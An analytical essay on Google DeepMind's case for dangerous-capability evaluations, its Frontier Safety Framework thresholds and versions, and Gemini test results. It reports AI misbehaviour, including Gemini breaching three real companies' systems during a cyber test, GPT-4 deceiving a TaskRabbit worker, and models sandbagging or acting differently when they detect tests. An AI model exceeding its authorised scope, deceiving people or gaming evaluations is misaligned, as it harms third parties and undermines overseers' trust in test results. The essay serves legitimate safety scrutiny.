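# Google DeepMind's case for dangerous-capability evaluations and its stated limits

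## Why test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and what the tests can miss

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, has argued for such testing since 2023. Its researchers have written in the same papers that the tests will miss some risks.

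Much of the argument goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, both rival developers; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team had already tested both companies' models; and academics from Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montréal.

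### The argument

The paper concerns "frontier" models, which Shevlane and colleagues loosely define as models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper with seven of the same authors, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues instead define a frontier model by its possible danger, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

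Shevlane and colleagues define "extreme" risks roughly as those that could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. Existing evaluations already covered bias, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text, but very few addressed harm on this scale.

The paper does not number its premises, but the case for testing rests on four:

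1. Training gives models abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw.
2. Some combinations of abilities would be enough for extreme harm, given misuse or misalignment.
3. Developers can act only on the dangers they detect.
4. Tests can detect many of these dangers.

The first premise had the best support in 2023. A developer chooses the data and the training procedure but can't fully predict which skills the model will learn. Anderljung and colleagues call this the "unexpected capabilities problem" and treat it as one of three reasons frontier models need special regulation.

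The second premise uses two terms, misuse and misalignment, that DeepMind researchers later defined more precisely in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Misuse means that a user deliberately instructs a model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment means that the model knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" includes acting for a reason that researchers could find in the model's internal activity, even if the model could not put that reason into words.

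There was little evidence that any model had a sufficient combination of abilities. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Shevlane (2023) called it "plausible (though uncertain)" that future systems would conduct cyberattacks or help design weapons. Two years later, Shah and colleagues still wrote that, on early evidence, existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. The premise is therefore that developers should look for the danger as a precaution, before anyone has seen it.

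Shevlane and colleagues list four uses for test results. First, if a smaller or partly trained model gives worrying results, the developer should delay or pause the training run, or train a weaker model. Second, results help the developer decide whether to release a model and with which restrictions, and the paper advises widening access gradually as evidence of safety builds up. Third, they help the developer decide how much security a model needs, both against thieves and against the model itself. Fourth, they give regulators, other laboratories and the public evidence to judge by. The paper recommends that developers consider reporting results outside the company, which matters for judging Google's own conduct in 2025. A footnote adds that developers should avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, since a bad result might force a change of plan.

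### Ability and inclination

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing its own goals, seeking power or resisting shutdown.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. Cyber-offence covers finding and exploiting flaws in software, then evading detection inside the network. Weapons acquisition includes giving someone usable instructions for assembling a biological weapon. Situational awareness means a model can detect whether its developers are training it, are testing it or have released it, and can behave differently in each case. An early DeepMind test for manipulation was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a word the researchers had picked in advance.

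Alignment is much harder to test. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do given a real chance to prevent it. Testers would need to be confident about the model's behaviour across a huge range of situations, most of which they cannot stage.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers a rule of thumb that avoids part of this difficulty. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Capability tests identify these models, and only they need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. This is sensible for a product with millions of users, since some of them will have bad intentions. DeepMind later set thresholds of this kind, called Critical Capability Levels.

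The rule also allows the argument that a model is too weak to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. If the model cannot do the harmful thing, its inclinations hardly matter and it needs no special safeguards. But this argument holds only if the testers have correctly established that the model cannot do it.

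### What the tests can miss

Shevlane and colleagues list six limitations, which they introduce as "at least five limitations". Most of them are different reasons to doubt that tests can detect the danger.

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its intermediate steps before answering. The improvement required no retraining, so testers who measured GPT-3 in its first months would have underestimated its ability, and they could not have detected the mistake from the results. This is why testers put so much work into elicitation, which means using prompting, extra training, software tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability.

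Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give a starker example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When researchers on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

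Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude from cases like this that a test can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. There is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit of what the model can do. Test results therefore give only a lower bound on ability, while an inability argument needs an upper bound.

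*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies by accepting the point about lower bounds and recommending that developers add conservative safety margins. How well this works depends on the model. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although even there it is difficult to rule out better tools built after release. With a large enough margin, an inability argument can be strong. But the same paper rates the argument "weak" on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore matters little for models far from being dangerous but a great deal for models close to it, where developers most need an answer.

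The risk from an ability that testers missed also depends on who might find it. To assess misuse, testers only need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers can. Shah and colleagues admit that it is "naive" to reason that if DeepMind's staff cannot cause harm with a model, then outsiders cannot either, because a determined attacker may put in far more effort. Testers can compensate with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The reliability of a pre-release test therefore depends partly on the company's security after release. The comparison with attackers does not apply to a misaligned model, which might use abilities that no human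 tester managed to bring out.

A model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested, a problem called deceptive alignment. Shevlane and colleagues raise this problem for alignment evaluations and give it as a reason not to rely on observed behaviour alone. A model could also undermine capability evaluations by deliberately doing badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

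In 2023 this was mostly a theoretical worry, but researchers now measure it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The paper also points out that safety claims based on tests have to be narrower if a model's behaviour varies with signs of a test, whether or not the model is "aware" in any deep sense.

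It is still unclear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that runs models on hazardous tasks, from chat to the control of robots. For three models with publicly downloadable weights, episodes were less often unsafe when the model suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of those episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the rest. This is a correlation, however, and the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and went ahead. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that test results can mislead in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

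**Unknown threat models.** A threat model describes how harm could come about. Testers write tests for the threat models they have thought of, but a very capable model, or a person using one, might find another way to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices biological threats that human experts overlook. This possibility weakens the fourth premise, because testers won't test for an ability they don't suspect matters. It also exposes a gap in the second premise, because nobody has a complete list of the combinations of abilities that may well be enough for extreme harm.

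**Factors outside the model.** A model may gain new powers from tools that other companies release later, or society may turn out to be less resilient than expected. Whether a set of abilities "suffices" for extreme harm therefore depends on more than the model, so the second premise needs to specify a date and a setting. Google DeepMind proposes continued monitoring and testing after release. Its paper does not cover structural risks, which depend especially heavily on social, political and economic forces.

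**Emergence.** Some abilities appear only in larger models, and performance on some tasks falls with scale before it rises. Tests on small models can therefore make a large one seem safer than it is. This weakens the fourth premise where it would be most useful, before the developer has built the dangerous system. There is also some tension with the first premise, because the unpredictability that makes testing important makes early warning unreliable.

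DeepMind's later work, by Shah and colleagues, relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Barnett and Thiergart had argued the year before that a warning sign is useful only if it comes before the danger, and that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder one meant to warn of it. Both positions could be right, since general ability could rise smoothly while the kind of specific skill that dangerous-capability tests have to catch appears suddenly.

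Shevlane and colleagues wanted a wide range of independent auditors and said that the field was under-developed. This is a practical weakness in the fourth premise that investment could fix. It remained in 2026, when Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents during tests by the same outside company, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four were part of one issue. A mistake by a shared supplier can therefore affect several competing developers.

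The last limit is overtrust. A developer may trust a clean set of results too much and release a risky model that it would otherwise have handled with care. A test that misses a dangerous capability can therefore lead to a worse decision than no test would have, even though in the third premise, detection is the step that makes good decisions possible.

### Hazards of testing

Testing can also cause harm of its own, and the paper describes four ways.

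Tests can spread dangerous knowledge. A published result may show that a new kind of attack works. Other people can train models on a dataset of hazardous questions, and a prompting technique that brings out a dangerous skill in one model may also work on similar models. The paper compares deliberately training a dangerous model for research to "gain-of-function" experiments on viruses. These risks conflict with the paper's call for transparency, because outsiders who want to check a test need details that a bad actor could use.

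Sharing results can also intensify competition. Scores for dangerous abilities tend to rise with a model's general strength, so a company that sees a rival's results may learn that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up. The paper suggests that developers report alignment problems to each other promptly, but disclose dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold and save further detail for the model's release. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of testing, finds that competition can prevent the build-up of resources that good tests require and can stop developers from acting on the results.

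The third hazard is superficial safety. If developers train a model on the test questions, either on purpose or because the questions leaked into the training data, passing no longer means much. The paper mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal and recommends keeping some tests private. Even honest developers can cause a subtler version of the problem. If they keep discarding models that fail, over many rounds they will favour training methods whose models pass, and some of those methods may produce models that only appear safe.

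A test can also do damage while it is running. The standard example in 2023 was mild. During a test of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center had the model send deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. In May 2026 Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini treated the sites as within the scope of the test and stopped once it identified them as belonging to real companies. OpenAI attributed its own incidents to a test environment with live internet access, where the models had been told they were in a simulation.

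### Whether testing is necessary

Shevlane and colleagues conclude that model evaluation is "necessary but not sufficient" for dealing with extreme risks. Testing alone is not enough if it can miss even one route to extreme harm, and they describe several that it can miss.

The first half does not follow from the four premises as they stand. They show that developers need some way to detect danger, and that tests are one way. The paper mentions another, the theoretical study of the incentives that training creates, and in that passage calls evaluation only "one of the main tools". Showing that tests are necessary requires a further premise, that nothing else would find what they find. The paper never argues for this directly, though its first premise lends it some support. If nobody can predict a model's abilities from how it was trained, somebody has to examine the finished model. Theory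 might help predict which goals training encourages, but it is hard to see how it could establish whether a particular model can exploit a particular software flaw.

The claim that developers can act only on what they detect is also too strong. A company could apply its strictest safeguards to every new frontier model without running a single test, or it could decline to build the model. Anderljung and colleagues partly favor this approach when they advise regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to regulate. Shah and colleagues explain that dangerous-capability evaluations are needed because strong safeguards can block beneficial uses and slow development. Testing is therefore necessary for a developer that wants to release some frontier models without the strictest safeguards. This claim is narrower and more defensible than the one in the 2023 paper.

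Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are useful but say that they should not be the main determinant of policy. They admit that they have no adequate answer to what should replace evaluations in that role. They recommend that developers commit in advance to halting development when a model crosses a conservative red line, at least until the developers can make a more principled case for its safety. Developers would still rely on a capability evaluation to learn that the model had crossed that line.

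## How the Frontier Safety Framework turns test results into decisions

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its models. It turns the 2023 paper's rule of thumb about dangerous abilities into a procedure. The company issued the first version in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), on 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.

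### The thresholds

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which do the same for harm that is "significant but not severe".

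The framework has five CCLs and two TCLs. Three CCLs and one TCL concern misuse. The others concern misalignment and machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning a model's ability to help build better AI.

| Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks with significant harm | None given |
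| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so much that severe harm could reasonably result | Level 2+ |
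| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None given |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Level 4 |

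The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, and higher levels protect a model's weights against theft by more capable attackers. Google added "Level 2+", which combines RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The wording of the thresholds leaves room for interpretation. A model reaches cyber uplift level 1 if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person, and the baseline, given in a footnote, is a world without generative AI. "Sufficient" means enough to add severe expected harm, so its meaning depends on "severe". Google does not quantify "severe", whereas Shevlane and colleagues gave rough numbers of deaths and dollars for "extreme" risks. "Expected" harm also requires an estimate of how likely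 attacks are and how much damage they would do.

### One model's path to release

Suppose Google has trained its most capable model yet, and the model is unusually good at finding software flaws.

The process begins with threat modelling. For the cyber part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They then asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost, and estimated for themselves how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates help testers decide how much uplift is "sufficient", though the estimates rest on the judgement of very few people.

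Google then has to assess the model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. The core of this assessment is "early warning evaluations", which are dangerous-capability evaluations based on the scenarios from threat modelling. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, because people outside Google will do the same. Low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, are exempt if an internal body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. The framework does not require the assessment before Google's own staff start using the model.

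Our imaginary model does well enough on the hacking tests to cross an alert threshold. DeepMind sets these thresholds slightly below each CCL, as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google must then analyse how close the model is and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets Google move a threshold that its own model has just crossed.

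DeepMind next decides whether the model has reached the CCL itself, but the evidence may be inconclusive. For example, the model might complete most of a simulated attack but get stuck at one stage, and the testers can't tell whether a skilled criminal could get it past that stage. DeepMind has a third verdict for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and applies safeguards accordingly.

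This verdict follows from the safety margin that DeepMind adds to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so applying safeguards only after a dangerous ability has been demonstrated would leave any missed ability without them. With a margin, safeguards start to apply somewhat below the CCL. Some models will fall within this margin, where nobody has shown whether the ability is present. DeepMind can lift the verdict after further analysis, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

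The verdict rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. But DeepMind sets it out in the Gemini 3 Pro report, and version 3.1 of the framework has no such category for the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and doesn't specify the width of the margin.

If DeepMind cannot rule out that our model has reached cyber uplift level 1, the company needs two kinds of safeguards. Security mitigations stop people from stealing or altering the weights, since a thief could remove any safety training. At Level 2+ they may include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Deployment mitigations limit what users can do with the model. Google can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, suspend accounts, verify users' identities, and fix "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around safety training.

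Staff then assess the residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards. They may consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and what other companies' models already allow. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case. An internal body, which the framework calls "the appropriate governance function", must accept the residual risk before release. Google may revise the safety case if incidents or monitoring provide new information.

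For misuse, this approval covers only releases outside Google. For ML R&D and misalignment, it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems or automate AI research. A misaligned model could do damage in these uses even if nobody outside Google had access to it.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the added capability could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

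### How the rules have changed

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, that existing models were not capable enough to pose these risks.

That version had the most precise timetable. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The early warning tests had to be ones that a model would pass while it was still more than one testing interval away from a CCL. A model that had not yet passed them would still be below the CCL at the next round of testing. This gave the safety buffer a definite size, but it depended on the researchers correctly predicting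 which tests a model would pass first. Version 3.1 sets no fixed interval and says only that Google may test more often if progress is fast.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in February 2025. It recommended a security level for each misuse and ML R&D threshold, widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and dropped autonomy as a separate domain. It also added thresholds for "deceptive alignment", which DeepMind defined broadly as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. In September 2025, version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the ML R&D thresholds.

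Version 3.1 added the TCLs and Level 2+ security, and restored a section on governance that version 3.0 had left out. It also changed how Google treats misalignment. The stealth and situational awareness TCL is defined in almost the same words as an earlier threshold, "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", which version 3.0 included as a CCL for illustration only, with no rules for accepting the risk. DeepMind has therefore moved the threshold down from severe to significant harm, while giving it the rules it lacked. Version 3.1 leaves out the next level up, at which monitoring a model's written reasoning would no longer be enough. DeepMind had never offered a safeguard for that level, only further research.

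Over the same period, Google DeepMind removed numbers from the thresholds. Version 2.0 set cyber uplift level 1 at a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more" compared with using 2024 AI tools. For accelerating AI research, version 1.0 set the threshold at a threefold speed-up, and version 2.0 gave a twofold speed-up as an example. Neither threshold has had a figure since version 3.0. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains that its newer method assesses expected real-world harm more directly, while the old one looked mainly at ability in isolation. This is a fair reason, because harm is what matters, but an outsider has a better chance of checking a claimed tenfold cost reduction than a judgement that expected harm is not yet severe.

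DeepMind also weakened its language on pausing development or deployment. In version 1.0, it wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such clause, although METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment as a common element of companies' safety policies.

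Under version 3.1, Google still may not release a model at a CCL until its governance function accepts the residual risk. A pause in development is much less certain. For a model at a misuse CCL, only the security condition applies to further development, and Google can meet it by judging its existing security adequate.

### Models below every threshold

If the assessment finds that a model has reached no threshold, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, on the grounds that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm. This is an inability argument, so its soundness depends on the tests and the threat models.

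Google requires a safety case for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), but not for one that hasn't. Tests are worst at proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability, yet this claim needs the least formal defence. A good safety margin reduces this problem. Google also continues to look for new risk domains, monitors models after release and applies ordinary safeguards to models below the thresholds. None of these measures requires a single document explaining why the tests were strong enough to rule out the ability.

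ML R&D is a partial exception. Google doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so in addition to test scores, it can look at whether its own research has sped up. No similar evidence exists for biological weapons.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

When Google assesses residual misuse risk, it may consider the capabilities of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". An attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from Gemini, and strict limits on Gemini would mostly inconvenience honest users.

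If every developer uses this reasoning, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard, because once one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, each of the others can show that its own release adds little risk. The clause also changes the baseline. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI when it decides whether a model has reached a CCL, but may compare the model with rival models when it decides whether to release it. A model could therefore be dangerous by the first measure and acceptable by the second, without any improvement in its safeguards.

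At every threshold, Google may consider its security adequate if it matches the protection others apply to similar models. But the framework doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for deploying models that reach the ML R&D and misalignment thresholds.

DeepMind's main defence is that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind calls security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions do much less good if others leave equally capable models exposed. In version 2.0 of the framework, the company also warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in version 3.0. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, so developers share some practices,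 but having a policy does not guarantee equal protection.

The collective-action argument is strongest for weight theft and misuse, where attackers can choose the least protected model. It is weaker for misalignment, because a model that sabotages work inside Google does harm there regardless of how rivals protect their own models.

### Who decides, and who checks

Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. It also says that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Dragan and colleagues gave the same reason in 2024, warning that safeguards could slow innovation and make useful abilities less widely available. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe the aim as addressing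 risks in proportion to their severity.

It is reasonable to have several levels of safeguards so that they are proportionate to the risk, and to leave some thresholds without numbers while the science is immature. METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, so Google had no agreed definition to adopt. But who makes a decision matters more when the decision depends more on judgement.

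Version 3.1 gives readers less information than version 2.0 about who makes decisions. In its single paragraph on governance, Google says that it has clearly defined responsibilities, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns, but names no body or post. Version 2.0 had only two sentences on governance but named three councils that might approve response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

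*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes a related criticism. It welcomes the TCLs and the stronger security, and calls the update a meaningful improvement. But it objects that the governance section does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google never distinguishes in practical terms, and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth threshold. The vague thresholds may be excusable because the science is immature, but Google does not need scientific progress to specify who can block a release.

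The framework defines outside scrutiny just as loosely. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a wide range of independent auditors. In version 1.0, DeepMind promised to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and reducing risks. Two years later, version 3.1 provides for outside experts "as needed" and says Google may engage external actors, including governments, "where appropriate". If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google only "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. The GovAI commentary contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

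Google does more in practice than the framework requires. For Gemini 3 Pro, independent groups tested the model with methods of their own choosing, and DeepMind considered their findings when deciding whether the model had reached any CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent testing for each of the three misuse domains. Outside testers can find abilities that Google's staff missed. The kind of auditor Shevlane and colleagues had in mind could also check whether the company drew the right conclusion from the results, but version 3.1 gives no outsider that role.

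## What the tests have found, from the first Gemini models to Gemini 4

DeepMind researchers published an early set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024). At that time, Google considered existing models too weak to pose the risks in its new framework. By October 2026, it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

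| Model | CBRN uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided at release, later judged not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | CCL not ruled out, because of biology | CCL not ruled out |

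### How a cyber score becomes a verdict

Google's approach to cyber risk centres on cost, because more people can carry out major attacks if a model makes them much cheaper. Google DeepMind therefore based its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro on what each phase of past attacks had cost and how much of that phase AI could automate.

In an invented example, an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 for reconnaissance and $200,000 for exploiting a flaw. If AI could do half of the reconnaissance and a quarter of the exploitation, the attacker would save $250,000, or 25% of the total. Google did not publish its own estimates or say how large a saving would mean a model had reached the CCL.

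To find out how much of this work Gemini 3 Pro could do, the testers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system. The older set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. It took an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. This score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold.

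Google expected the older challenges to become too easy, so it worked with an outside company on 13 harder ones. Each simulates a whole attack, in which a model might have to find a way into a network, map it and then break in further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

The score of 0 out of 13 shows only that the model didn't manage a whole attack alone. On Google's own cost model, partial automation also makes attacks cheaper, so a criminal could save money by using the model for the stages it can do and handling the rest. Scores for each stage would help readers judge how much, but Google published only the number of complete attacks and called the results preliminary. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but struggled more with hard ones.

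The scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and about a 78% chance within 75. Allowing many attempts is a good way to measure what a model can do, because attackers can try repeatedly too, although on a real network each failure might alert the defenders. But comparing models is harder because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts but more steps in each, and extra tools. Google warns that scores from different generations are not strictly comparable.

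The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cyber tasks but again reached only the alert threshold, according to a passage from its model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents.

### Four kinds of CBRN test

Anyone planning a biological or chemical attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Google combines several kinds of test. The most realistic ones take the most work.

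Multiple-choice benchmarks test knowledge of laboratory biology (LAB-Bench) and of solving problems in virology experiments (VCT). Google treats this knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that can't answer the questions, even with good elicitation, is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, but one that can answer them may still give vague or incomplete instructions. Gemini 3 Pro improved on LAB-Bench but not significantly on VCT.

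Open-ended questions test whether a model's answers would be of practical use. Assessors look at how accurate and detailed the answers are, and whether they add anything to what is already online. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but contained little that was new, and they lacked the detail an attacker with limited resources would need. Their main benefit was saving time. Google writes these questions in advance, so testers can't follow up on a promising answer.

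In expert red-teaming, specialists work through an attack scenario stage by stage and try to get more help from the model than an internet search would provide. They found minimal uplift from Gemini 3 Pro in all four CBRN domains. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was on the web. Experts know what to ask and can spot mistakes, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would. They may also overlook how much a novice would gain from explanations that they don't need themselves. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model could save trained users time but was of little use to less trained ones and sometimes set them back.

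Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised laboratory trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The trial compared novices who had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet, on physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Random assignment makes it more likely that any difference between the groups comes from the models. The trial also covered practical skills that written tests miss.

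Google found no evidence in preliminary results from the trial, or in its other CBRN tests, that Gemini 3 Pro would give dangerous uplift. But the trial had used an older Gemini model. Physical trials take time, so the most realistic evidence may often be about a model the developer has already replaced.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the new threshold

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold and provided uplift in some stages of some harmful scenarios. Google needed "further study" to decide whether it had reached the CCL. Based on an internal safety case, Google released the model with extra safeguards, including account bans and monitoring for misuse.

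In the Gemini 3 Pro report three months later, Google DeepMind wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that the CCL had been met, but that later analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". It had also recalibrated its assessment to reflect real-world harm more closely. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold, though it beat Deep Think on part of LAB-Bench.

This may have been better calibration. The August assessment relied heavily on the model's technical knowledge, and Google acknowledged at the time that a real attack would also require restricted materials and specialised skills. By November, Google had evidence from the laboratory trial. It had also changed the definition of the CCL, but had not simply loosened it. The old definition concerned helping a "low-resourced actor" cause a mass casualty event. The new one also covers attackers with medium resources,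 and requires additional expected harm on a severe scale instead of a mass casualty event.

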